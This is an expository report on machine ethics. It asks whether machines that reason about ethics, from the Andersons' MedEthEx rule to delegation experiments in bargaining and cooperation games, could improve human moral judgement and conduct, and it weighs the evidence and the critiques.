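# Could machines that reason about ethics improve human moral behaviour?

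## What is claimed, and what would count as improvement

Machine ethics is a field of research that aims to build machines able to reason about right and wrong. It took shape in the early 2000s out of concern about autonomous systems. A robot that looks after elderly patients or a car that drives itself will face choices that matter to people, and its designers cannot specify the right answer to each one in advance. Most of the field's work concerns how the machines behave, but some machine ethicists also claim that such machines would improve human behaviour. They argue that designers who had to spell out ethics for a computer would understand it better, and that users would have help against their own bias and self-interest. They also argue that machines able to give reasons for their actions could take part in the everyday practice of asking for explanations, laying blame and making amends.

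For years, the idea that machines that reason about ethics could improve human moral behaviour was mostly a hope. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) surveyed the reasons for and against machine ethics and described some of the benefits as "mostly speculative promises". Experiments now provide evidence on several of these promises, but their results are easy to misread without some agreement on what counts as a machine that reasons about ethics and what counts as better behaviour.

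### The claim in its boldest form

*How Machines Might Help Us Achieve Breakthroughs in Ethical Theory* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) is the most ambitious early statement of the claim. It presents the argument of Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who launched the research programme with Michael Anderson of the University of Hartford. She writes that AI researchers take up machine ethics mainly to calm public fears that intelligent machines will mistreat people, but she thinks a more important goal is within reach. She hopes for breakthroughs in ethical theory, and also that dealing with "ethical" machines might inspire people to behave more ethically themselves.

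She traces much human wrongdoing to a few causes. People get carried away by emotion and act irrationally. They think mostly of their own desires and goals, and they adopt the values of those around them without reflection. They also lack good role models, and when their heroes behave badly, they have an excuse for not trying harder.

These tendencies affect moral behaviour at different points. Someone who has absorbed the prejudices of their neighbourhood has a mistaken view of what is right, while someone in a rage may have a sound view and act against it. Egoism can either distort a person's judgement or override it. A machine that corrected one of these failings could leave the others unchanged, and it is not obvious that one kind of machine would correct them all.

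Anderson argues that machines could serve as moral role models in an article published on the World Economic Forum's site as *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016) and in the press as *The promise of ethical machines*. She argues that people can think about ethics more objectively when considering how a machine should behave. They will not want to build in evolved human habits, such as favouring oneself and one's group, and will require the machine to treat everyone with respect. She concludes that the machines will probably behave better than most human beings and serve as "positive role models for us all".

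The last step is the doubtful one, because people admire an honest official partly for what the official gave up by being honest, and a machine with no interests of its own gives up nothing by being fair. Whether anyone would take such a machine as an example is an empirical question. In a later interview, published as *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Anderson said the programme's main purpose is to ensure that autonomous systems treat people ethically. "Secondarily", it offers a chance to become clearer about ethics, in a way she hopes will inspire people to behave better.

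### What it takes for a machine to reason about ethics

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew the distinctions that much of the field relies on. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with "ethical impact agents", which are things whose operation has good or bad effects, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit device warns the pilot that the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and determine what someone should do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can also do this, but they have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things in the world) and free will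 as well. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents, because full ones might never exist and researchers who aimed only for implicit ones would be "content with too little".

Cave and colleagues found two ambiguities in this vocabulary. The word "agent" suggests that the machine has responsibilities or even rights, so they prefer to talk of machines. This report follows them and uses "explicit ethical machine" for a machine that represents and reasons about ethical principles or reasons, without implying that it is conscious. The word "ethical" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "in accordance with ethics" or "concerned with ethics". A cash machine that does not defraud its users is ethical in the first sense, which they call "ethically aligned". A machine that can reason about ethics is ethical in the second sense, though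 it may still reach bad decisions, as human reasoners often do.

They deliberately define reasoning broadly, as processing information to produce a solution to a problem. Ethical reasoning is reasoning that addresses ethical problems. Almost any automatic decision might then seem to qualify, so they also measure its significance by how hard the ethical problem is, given the machine's resources and inputs. They imagine a system that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin once the level passes a fixed threshold. Inferring the blood sugar is hard, but the ethical problem is trivial because the designers have already supplied the rule. By contrast, a care robot faces a significant ethical problem if it must work out a rule for when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect the patient's refusal of medicine. Both are what the philosopher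 W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them.

By this definition a present-day language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can count as an explicit ethical machine. Suppose a woman writes that her father is dying and doesn't know about the debts her brother has run up, and she asks whether she should tell him. Nobody has written a rule for this case, so the model has to work from her description and question. This is a hard ethical problem relative to the input, because to give useful advice the model has to pick out what matters morally in the story, such as the father's interest in settling his affairs and the brother's trust, and weigh these against one another. If the woman adds that her father has asked outright about money, the balance changes and the advice should change with it.

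Moor's wording allows for this. He accepted that a machine might acquire ethical insight through the training of a neural network, which is how language models are made. An earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), required only that an explicit agent "have, or at least act as if it had" general principles that it fits to different situations, so nobody has to find a principle written down inside the machine. Moor added that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that one machine can be of more than one kind. A chatbot is close to the cash machine when it only refuses requests for poison recipes, but not when it discusses the dying father.

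A machine doesn't seem to need to understand what is at stake for its ethical reasoning to affect human behaviour. Its advice can help or mislead the woman whether or not it understands what a father is. Some philosophers will object that real ethical reasoning requires such understanding. Cave and colleagues acknowledge this stronger sense of "reasoning" but set it aside, since machine ethicists are usually interested in the weaker one.

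Cave and colleagues raise the more practical worry that a machine's explanations are "just-so" stories unless they reflect, at least to some degree, the process that led to its decision. This matters a lot to someone who wants to hold the machine to account, and much less to someone who only wants considerations to think about. Michael Anderson raised a different doubt in the 2021 interview. He said that systems trained by deep learning come out of unvetted data as black boxes, and that he could not see how anyone would guarantee their ethical behaviour. His doubt is about whether such machines are ethically aligned, and it leaves open whether they reason about ethics in the weak sense.

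Moor also proposed a way to measure a machine's competence. Since people disagree about the right answers, he thought the best evidence would be the machine's justifications. If they were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would establish its competence in the area concerned. Language models create a problem for this test that he may not have foreseen. A justification can persuade without being sound, so a system that writes fluently might pass and still leave its readers with worse views.

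### Whose behaviour, and which part of it

Cave and colleagues sort the possible benefits of ethical reasoning in machines in two ways. The first is whether the decision-maker whose behaviour improves is a machine or a human who uses one. The second is whether the improvement lies in single decisions or in how the decision-maker fits into morality as a social system. In their account, morality includes social practices as well as standards for individual acts. People rely on and trust one another, ask for and give explanations, and offer apologies or reparations when they have done wrong. A decision-maker can fit well or badly into these practices whether or not its individual decisions are right.

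| Decision-maker | Single decisions | Fit with the moral system |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A care robot works out whether another reminder to take medicine is due care or undue paternalism | A hospital system explains which values it put first when it ranked patients, so that people can challenge the ranking |
| Human | A program points out that a diner's steak order conflicts with a commitment to mitigating climate change | People come to understand why they disagree, and can negotiate or live with the disagreement |

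The bottom row is about human behaviour, and the case for the bottom-left cell is the most familiar. Bias, self-interest and sloppy reasoning distort people's decisions, and people easily persuade themselves that what they did was fine. Machine ethicists have argued that an automatic reasoner would be free of many of these faults and could extend human moral reasoning as a pocket calculator extends arithmetic. Such a system is a moral adviser, which helps a person decide what is right.

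The top row relates to people less directly. A machine that explains its decisions gives people something to question and contest, which may or may not make them better at holding one another to account. Delegation, where someone has a machine carry out a decision or task for them, belongs partly to each row because the machine performs the act but a person chooses the instructions, and that choice can be honest or dishonest.

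The moral standard a machine would have to meet depends on its role. Cave and colleagues distinguish between a minimum that people would accept from a human, higher levels that they would find desirable, and a level above any existing human standard. Anderson's role models would have to behave better than most people do, but an adviser would not. A second reader who writes no better than the author still catches mistakes, and a moral adviser of ordinary quality might do the same.

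### Judgement, intention and conduct

The diner with the steak might agree with the program that her order is inconsistent with her commitment, but eat the steak anyway. She might resolve to order something else next time, and then forget. Or she might send the plate back, which is the only one of these responses that changes what she does.

A moral judgement is what a person says is right, an intention is what they say they will do, and conduct is what they do when something is at stake. To study how people respond when a shop gives them too much change, a researcher can ask them whether it is wrong to keep the money, ask whether they would return it, or have a cashier give them too much and watch what they do. Judgements and intentions are easy to measure because participants give up nothing by answering.

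People who design moral advisers already know that the three can diverge. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Introduction*, describe a proposal by Helen Seville and Debora Field for an Ethical Decision Assistant, a program available to everyone on the World Wide Web. It would point out the short-term and long-term consequences of acting and of failing to act, and it would emphasise consistency. It would also use virtual reality to let people "experience" the consequences of a choice in advance, so that they would be less likely to err through weakness of will, which means judging one course best and taking another. The virtual reality would serve no purpose if correct judgement were enough to produce correct conduct.

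Conduct can also improve without any change in judgement. The owner of Moor's digital watch keeps more promises to be on time than before, although her thinking about promises has not changed.

### When a change is an improvement

A researcher needs to compare people's answers with and without a machine to show that it changed their moral views. Showing that it improved those views also requires a standard for judging them, and on many moral questions people dispute the standard as much as the answer.

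Deontological judgement assesses acts by rules and duties, such as the duty not to kill, while utilitarian judgement assesses them by their total consequences for well-being. Many experiments use dilemmas that set the two against each other, typically by asking whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five. A utilitarian will tend to answer yes, and someone who holds to a strict duty not to kill will answer no. If a conversation with a machine moves participants from no to yes, nobody can call the change progress or decline without taking a side in a dispute that philosophers have had since the eighteenth century.

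One way to avoid the dispute is to measure people against their own considered values, meaning those they would hold after reflecting on the relevant facts. By this standard, an adviser succeeds if it brings the diner's choices closer to what she cares about. Seville and Field lean this way for personal dilemmas, where they think an individual's own values will and should play a role. The weakness is that a person's choices also affect others. If a landlord sincerely does not care about his tenants, even after reflection, good advice of this kind would help him act on that indifference more effectively, at their expense.

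Uncontested norms avoid that problem. Hardly anyone defends lying for money or cheating a partner in a game, so if participants lie less after talking to a machine, most people will agree that they behaved better. Experiments on conduct often measure honesty for this reason, and because researchers can check it. But such norms cover the easy part of ethics. The woman with the dying father already accepts that she should be honest and keep confidences, and she wants help because she cannot do both.

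Expert agreement can measure improvement in somewhat more cases. Cave and colleagues note that the Andersons' guidance systems learned from cases that human ethicists agreed how to resolve, and that such a system might raise other people to the level of that consensus. Michael Anderson defends the idea in an interview, arguing that ethics has experts as any academic discipline does, and that most people's intuitive approach is full of partiality and inconsistency. Susan Leigh Anderson concedes in the same interview, however, that on matters of life and death "even ethicists disagree" about how to weigh the relevant factors. Expert agreement cannot measure improvement where experts disagree, and those are often the cases on which people most want advice.

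Consistency is the least demanding standard. It requires people to treat like cases alike and hold commitments that fit together, and researchers can test for it without settling any moral question. But people can become more consistent by changing for the worse. Someone who cares about the climate but eats steak can resolve the conflict by giving up steak or by deciding that she never cared much about the climate. A thorough bigot may also be more consistent than a decent person with a few blind spots.

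None of the four criteria suits every experiment. A result that meets two or three of them is much more convincing evidence of improvement than a result that meets only one, and a result that meets none shows only a change.

### Better than what?

The size of any benefit also depends on what the machine is compared with. The easiest comparison is with people who get no advice, and it makes the machine look best. Part of the benefit of describing a dilemma to a chatbot may come from pausing or from putting the problem into words, and people might get that part by writing the problem down on paper.

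Comparison with a human adviser is a harder test. People have long taken their moral problems to friends, relatives, clergy and ethics committees. A machine that does no better than these may still be worth having because it is cheap and available at night, but that would be a case for convenience, which is a weaker claim than Anderson's.

The third comparison, with a machine that does no ethical reasoning, is central because the claim is that reasoning about ethics makes the difference. Cave and colleagues argue that even if ethical reasoning improves a machine's own decisions, one should ask whether it is cost-effective compared with other options. Cash machines deter fraud with cards, codes and withdrawal limits, without solving any significant ethical problem. The same question applies to improving users' behaviour. An expenses program that discusses honesty with employees might reduce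 false claims, but so might one that only asks for a photograph of the receipt.

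## What designers learn by writing ethics down for a machine

People can follow moral advice that leaves a lot unsaid. An adult told to keep her promises unless something more important comes up already has a rough sense of what counts as more important. A computer has no such sense, so its designers have to spell out what counts and how much. Machine ethicists argue that this is good for the designers. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest." A theory precise enough to run on a computer gives an answer in every case it covers, including cases its designers would rather not think about. When the answers contradict one another or are plainly wrong, the designers have to repair the theory or change their minds, and either should make their thinking clearer and more consistent.

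The Andersons think Ross's theory of prima facie duties leaves room for dishonesty. Suppose a man has promised to clear his elderly parents' gutters today, and a friend who once did him a favour rings to say that her car has broken down. He has a duty to keep his promise and a duty to return the favour, and Ross's only advice on which should prevail was to use intuition. The Andersons object that people may have no intuition about such a case, or conflicting ones, and that they tend to stress whichever duty lets them do what suits them. A man who hates ladders, for example, would tend to give more weight to returning the favour. A written procedure for weighing duties would remove that excuse, so precision could in principle affect how people behave as well as what they believe.

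### A utilitarian calculator

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) begins with hedonistic act utilitarianism, which already looks like a calculation. The theory measures well-being as pleasure minus displeasure and counts everyone equally. The paper's program, Jeremy, asks the user to rate how each action would affect each person, from 2 for very pleasurable to −2 for very displeasurable, and how likely the effect is, with 0.8 for very likely, 0.5 for somewhat likely and 0.2 for not very likely. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total.

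Suppose that killing one person would very likely save five, and the user enters death as −2 and survival as 2. With "very likely" counted as 0.8, the five survivors contribute 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8 and the victim −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, so killing scores 6.4. Refusing to kill scores −6.4, so the program recommends killing. Anderson and colleagues use a case like this to show that the theory fails one of their four requirements, because it disagrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. The theory meets the other three, since it is consistent, covers every dilemma and can be made practical.

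The program Jeremy makes the tension between utilitarianism and justice hard to miss, but John Stuart Mill was already trying to reconcile the two in the nineteenth century. Jeremy mainly helped the team narrow the options. It convinced nobody that utilitarianism was right, and it led the team to look for a procedure that could handle several duties at once.

### A rule for refused treatment

That procedure became MedEthEx, a program that advises health-care workers on one type of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused the treatment a doctor recommended, and the doctor must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

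The team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields. They used three duties from a standard textbook, Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy is the duty to let patients make their own decisions. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm, which here also means not allowing harm that the doctor could have prevented. Beneficence is the duty to promote the patient's welfare. A patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous if he understands his condition and what will happen without treatment, and is sufficiently free of constraints. These can be external, such as pressure from others or lack of money, or internal, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

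Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For non-maleficence, −2 means that the action will probably allow severe harm and −1 that it will allow some harm, while +1 means that it will prevent some harm and +2 that it will prevent severe harm. The scores for beneficence work similarly, with quality of life in place of harm. For autonomy, accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, while trying again scores −1. No action scores −2 for autonomy, because nobody in this dilemma forces treatment on the patient.

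Anderson and Anderson work through the case of a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, but they are unlikely to be severe, and he understands the risk.

| Action | Respect for autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up the scores gives 0 for accepting the decision and +1 for trying again. Medical ethicists, however, would say that the doctor should accept the decision, so the program has to learn a rule other than addition.

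Giving the duties different weights does not solve the problem either. Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate, and their own scores show this. In their first training case, the patient's religious refusal will probably lead to his death, and the correct answer is still to accept it. Accepting scores 3 points better on autonomy and 4 points worse on non-maleficence, so even without counting beneficence, autonomy must weigh more than 4/3 as much as non-maleficence. But when a refusal is not fully autonomous, and accepting it would allow some harm and lose no other benefit, the rule the program eventually learned is to try again. That requires non-maleficence to weigh more than autonomy, so no fixed pair of weights fits both cases.

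The team instead used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that takes true and false examples of a relation and searches for logical rules that cover all the true examples and none of the false ones. Here the relation is "supersedes", meaning that one action is ethically preferable to another. For the patient who will probably die, it is true that accepting supersedes trying again, and false that trying again supersedes accepting. The team supplied four true examples and made four false ones by swapping the two actions in each. The correct answers came from the work of philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

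The program learned from these examples that a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. She should accept all other refusals. The rule gives more weight to harm than to lost benefit, in line with Ross's view that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them.

There are 18 possible cases. A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and accepting it can allow no harm, some harm or severe harm, and lose no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 combinations. The rule tells the doctor to accept in all nine cases of fully autonomous refusal. For the other nine, it gives these answers:

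| Harm allowed by accepting | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The Andersons used four of the 18 cases for training and report that the rule gives the correct answer in the other 14. They also used the rule in EthEl, a system for elder care, to decide when a patient's refusal of medication is serious enough to report to a supervisor.

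The table and the nine cases outside it clearly imply that a doctor should not try even once more to persuade a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous, however much the patient stands to lose. Some readers will find this too strict, since one more conversation doesn't force anything on the patient. According to the argument from formalisation, such discomfort is to be expected and is useful, because a reader who objects has to say whether a second conversation deserves its score of −1, whether the model has left out a duty, or whether the ethicists were wrong about the case.

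### Is the rule new knowledge?

The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was "clearly implicit" in the ethicists' judgements. They cite it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful principles once ethics is precise enough.

The 14 untrained cases are weaker evidence than they may seem. They are combinations of scores, so they don't test whether two doctors would score the same patient the same way. Answers also counted as correct if they matched the ethicists' existing opinion. Success therefore shows that a short rule can reproduce the pattern in that opinion, but it could not have shown that the opinion was mistaken.

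A rule of this kind can still be worth having. Native speakers of English put adjectives in a particular order without being able to say what the order is, so a linguist who writes it down has discovered something about English speakers. The Andersons' rule likewise adds to what is known about bioethicists, but it adds to what is known about right and wrong only if the bioethicists' judgements were sound.

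The stronger case for new moral knowledge comes from a method they proposed for later work. A machine would question ethicists about many dilemmas and look for pairs with identical scores but different recommended actions. Suppose the ethicists would challenge one patient's refusal and accept another's, though the scores match, perhaps because the first patient has young children. To explain the difference, the ethicists would have to recognise a duty to dependants that the scheme had omitted, or make the scale finer. People who did this would learn what their judgements depend on, and they might find a distinction they could not defend.

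The Andersons write that when such a pair turns up, either the cases differ in some morally relevant way that nobody has yet identified or the scale is too coarse. But the ethicists may also have made a mistake. The danger is that designers who always respond by adding a feature can make any set of judgements consistent, including a prejudiced one. A hospital whose staff argue longer with rich patients than with poor ones could fit its practice perfectly by adding wealth to the list of features. Designers would refuse to add it only if they already thought wealth was irrelevant, and they cannot learn that from the program.

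The Andersons also hope that a framework showing the features of a dilemma and their intensity will bring people closer to agreement. They think it may resolve some disputes and will show precisely what the others are about. The second hope is quite plausible. If a patient refuses surgery because he is terrified of anaesthetics, two doctors who disagree about him may find that they agree on the rule and differ only over whether his fear makes the refusal less than fully autonomous. That is a better argument to have, because they can talk to the patient about it. MedEthEx gives no evidence that the framework can resolve disputes, since its makers chose a dilemma on which experts already agreed. They also advise against letting machines act where ethicists have reached no consensus, which would keep their systems away from the disputes that most need settling.

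### Whether anyone needs to build the machine

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, then at Delft University of Technology, reject the idea that building moral machines improves our understanding of morality. They trace it to the computer scientist James Gips, who hoped in 1994 that building artificial ethical reasoners would teach people about the assumptions inside ethical theories and "how to behave more ethically ourselves". They answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason about morality. Research in moral psychology suggests that emotions, evolutionary history and irrelevant features of a situation all influence human moral judgement. A programmer who implements a theory therefore learns about the theory and not about human morality.

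This is a good objection to the claim that such programs explain how people behave, but it doesn't apply to the claim that they help work out what people ought to do. MedEthEx won't explain why people return lost wallets, and someone who wants to know that should study people. The Andersons, however, were asking when a doctor ought to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, and facts about how doctors usually reason do not settle that. Their method also starts from experts' judgements about cases and takes only the list of duties from theory.

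*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies that do not all defend the same thing. The Andersons expect writing ethics down for machines to reveal unstated principles and inconsistencies that people have to resolve, to shift attention from the extreme hypothetical dilemmas of ethics courses to real ones, and to offer a fresh perspective. On the last point, they compare asking how machines should treat us with John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will hold in society. Since anyone might turn out to be the most disadvantaged person, everyone has reason to protect that person.

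The philosopher Erica Neely argues, more modestly and more plausibly, that driverless cars force people to confront an ethical problem that already existed but that they had ignored. Any driver might face an unavoidable collision and have to choose what to hit, but most people avoid thinking about it. The designers of a driverless car can't avoid it so easily. The roboticist Alan Winfield values ethical machines as scientific models, because he holds that building something tests whether we understand it. He has run experiments in which a very simple ethical robot faces a balanced dilemma, and concluded, among other things, that robots do not resolve dilemmas better than people. His co-authors disagree on this point. Ben Byford accepts that the search for a morality that is both computable and acceptable may fail, but thinks researchers would still learn the limits of computable moral reasoning.

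In *Making Moral Machines*, Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan of Macquarie University agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that psychology can teach us a lot about morality, but deny that it is the only source. They point out that philosophers have long asked whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm, and that attempts to build moral machines help to answer the question. They cite the MedEthEx rule, which one such attempt revealed, and GenEth, a later program by the Andersons that helps to find principles in other fields by examining expert judgements. They concede that similar progress was perhaps possible without building machines, but say it doesn't follow that anyone would have made it.

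All 18 cases in MedEthEx fit on one sheet of paper, and a committee of ethicists could have marked each one "accept" or "try again" by hand and then looked for the pattern. The useful discipline is listing the duties, scoring every case and leaving no gaps, and people can do this without a machine. Building one mostly gives them a motive to do the tedious work. A machine adds more when there are many duties and cases, because a program can check thousands of combinations for contradictions and nobody can do that by hand. Designers of a machine that people need anyway also gain this clarity with little extra work, but it is a weak reason to build a machine that nobody otherwise needs.

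### From clearer ethics to better conduct

Even if designers do come to understand ethics better, they may not behave better in the way Gips hoped. The MedEthEx rule tells health-care workers when to accept a patient's refusal, but the people who learned most from writing it were a philosopher and two computer scientists, who seldom face that decision. Writing the rule would improve their own conduct only if it also strengthened more general habits, such as treating like cases alike or noticing when they have given a convenient duty too much weight.

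The rule also leaves room for the self-interest it was supposed to exclude. A tired doctor who wants to go home can no longer claim that autonomy matters more today. But she can enter the patient's refusal as fully autonomous when she has good reason to doubt it, and MedEthEx will recommend accepting it. Misdescribing the case may be harder than misweighing the duties, because she has to answer specific questions about the patient and a colleague could check her answers. Without such a check, a precise rule can make a bad decision look rigorous.

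Ethics professors reflect on ethics more than almost anyone, so their behaviour offers an indirect test of whether such reflection improves conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 philosophers in other specialisms and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, giving to charity and answering students' emails. For some of these, they also had direct measures of behaviour to compare with the professors' self-reports.

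The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, notably eating meat and giving to charity. They did not behave unequivocally better than both of the other groups on any of the eight issues, and they were not reliably better at living up to their own views. Their behaviour matched their stated views more closely than the other groups' did on voting, but less closely on charitable giving.

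These results are evidence against assuming that clearer ethics leads to better conduct. They do not show that studying ethics has no effect, because Schwitzgebel and Rust compared existing groups and did not assign anyone to a career. People who worry about their own failings may be drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. Designers also have to commit to an answer that will affect patients, whereas most ethicists can publish an article on conflicting duties without resolving the conflict. Making that commitment may change people in a way that reflection does not. Still, ethicists have usually spent decades on questions that a designer may consider for only one project, so anyone who expects the project to improve a person's character more than the career does needs to explain why.

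In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson describes a change in her views on machine autonomy. She and Michael Anderson had long held that machines should not act autonomously in life-and-death decisions. She now thinks driverless cars are different, since they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the public should have a say in how the cars behave in dangerous situations. She credits discussions with the researcher Edmond Awad for persuading her that public opinion should have a role. This is a thoughtful revision by someone who has spent years making ethics computable, but it is hard to say how much the programming contributed, because she attributes part of the change to conversations with a colleague. The change she describes is also in her views on policy rather than in her conduct.

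Precision can serve bad purposes too. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield describes work with Dieter Vanderelst in which changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. The ethical rules took up only a few lines, so anyone who knew where they were could reverse them. Similarly, a designer who has worked out exactly which facts make a refusal fully autonomous knows what to ask a frightened patient, but also what to write in the notes to make an awkward refusal look final.

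A direct test would have to observe designers when they have something at stake. An employer could randomly assign some programmers to write rules for deciding which expense claims are honest, and others to write equally difficult rules for scheduling meetings, then later compare the accuracy of both groups' own expense claims. If the first group's claims were more accurate, that would support Gips, though the employer would also need to rule out that the group had merely learned how the company catches cheats. The Andersons' evaluation of MedEthEx compares the rule's answers with those of ethicists, so it tests the rule rather than its designers. Experiments on people who program machines to act for them observe choices with real stakes, but they measure only what people tell the machine to do.

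## How people behave when they program or instruct a machine to act for them

Many people already tell machines how to act for them. A seller on an auction site sets the lowest price her software may accept, and a taxpayer tells a program what to claim. People who give such instructions decide earlier than they would if they acted in person, often for many cases at once, and they need not be present when the machine carries out the decision. In some experiments, instructing a machine made people fairer and more cooperative than they were when acting for themselves, and in others it made them more willing to cheat.

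### Deciding for a car in advance

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) describes an experiment with a simulated car that had an air conditioner. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans recruited online each played with three other people. When the car stopped, they could switch on the air conditioner for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy. The choice was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all are selfish than if all cooperate. The players faced this choice ten times and could not communicate. Half decided in the moment, and the other half programmed the car's decisions beforehand.

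The programmers left the air conditioner off significantly more often. This held wherever people had placed themselves on a scale from selfish to selfless.

Four further experiments, which Carne summarises in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, brought the total to 1,225 volunteers. De Melo and colleagues used the second experiment to look for the cause, and concluded that programming encourages cooperation by making people pay less attention to selfish short-term rewards. In the third, players could reprogram their cars during the game, and the difference remained. In the fourth, players adjusted their programs to how the others had behaved. The fifth replaced the car with an abstract dilemma and produced the same effect.

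The volunteers played a game at their computers, and the experiment made nobody hot, so it did not test whether a driver sweating at a traffic light gives in to a desire she would not have felt at home. The reward that became less tempting was part of the game. The effect could be larger when the discomfort is real, or it could disappear when the machine's owner has a lot to lose.

The researchers also point out that owners may not make these decisions alone, since manufacturers and governments have a say in how cars behave. Other owners may influence them too. The same three researchers later studied life-and-death settings, and USC Viterbi's *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common* (2021) reports that they suggested publicizing how peers had programmed their cars for self-sacrifice might lead more owners to choose it. But if people copy one another's settings, selfish settings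 could spread in the same way.

### Fair offers and hard bargains

An earlier paper by the team, *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), used two bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The impunity game is the same except that the proposer keeps his share either way, so a rejection costs only the person who makes it.

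Participants played for 20 tickets in a $30 lottery. Some dealt with the other player directly. Others first told a computer agent, a program that represented them, what to offer or which offers to accept, and it followed their instructions exactly. A final experiment used a longer negotiation over the sale of mobile phones.

| Task | Measure | Acting directly | Instructing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
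| Making an offer | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Answering an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | Share accepted | 62% | 39% |
| The same task with new participants | Share accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Negotiating with a stubborn buyer | Share reaching agreement | 44% | 23% |

The difference in offers is less than one ticket and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The difference in how people answered unfair offers is larger and appeared again in a second sample.

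De Melo and colleagues count rejecting a bad offer as fairness because the person gives up a gain to uphold the norm of equal division. That is reasonable in the two simple games, where everyone can see that 2 tickets out of 20 is a poor share, but less convincing in the negotiation. The buyer was a script whose first offer was worth 30 of a possible 760 points to the seller. Sellers who had instructed an agent still demanded 484 points on average in their last offer, against 307 for those who negotiated directly. But the sellers did not know what the deal was worth to the buyer, so they could not tell what an equal split would be. They may have been defending fairness or just trying to get more for themselves, and those who reached no agreement won no tickets. The paper itself cites work by Grosz and colleagues in which people programmed agents to be more demanding than they were in person.

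The most informative experiment in the series added a group with no agent. These participants stated in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, from 0 to 20 tickets, and then played for themselves. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost exactly the same share as people who had instructed an agent. In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, some of the 145 participants instructed another person instead of a computer. The acceptance rate was 38% through a human representative, 37% through a computer and 53% in direct play.

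The machine therefore seems to matter very little. The researchers think that someone who has to answer every possible offer looks for a rule that fits them all, such as the norm of equal division. They also considered concern for reputation, which is unlikely because the games were anonymous, and planning for future encounters, which is unlikely because nobody met the same partner twice.

Any gain in fairness from bargaining through an agent may be lost when the other side uses one too. In the 2018 experiment, people offered an average of 7.27 tickets to a human and 6.34 to an agent that represented a human. If the two effects simply add up, offers would stay about the same when both sides use agents, because people offer 0.83 more tickets when they instruct an agent and 0.93 fewer when they face one.

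### Reaching a shared target

People who program a machine may also cooperate more because they cannot go back on their decision. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) favour this explanation in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a public account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90% chance of losing it all.

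Eight of 12 groups reached the target when members played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each member picked a ready-made agent and 7 of 8 when each customised one. The researchers suggest that choosing an agent in advance prevents people from giving in to the temptation to stop paying, or from retaliating when others seem to let the group down.

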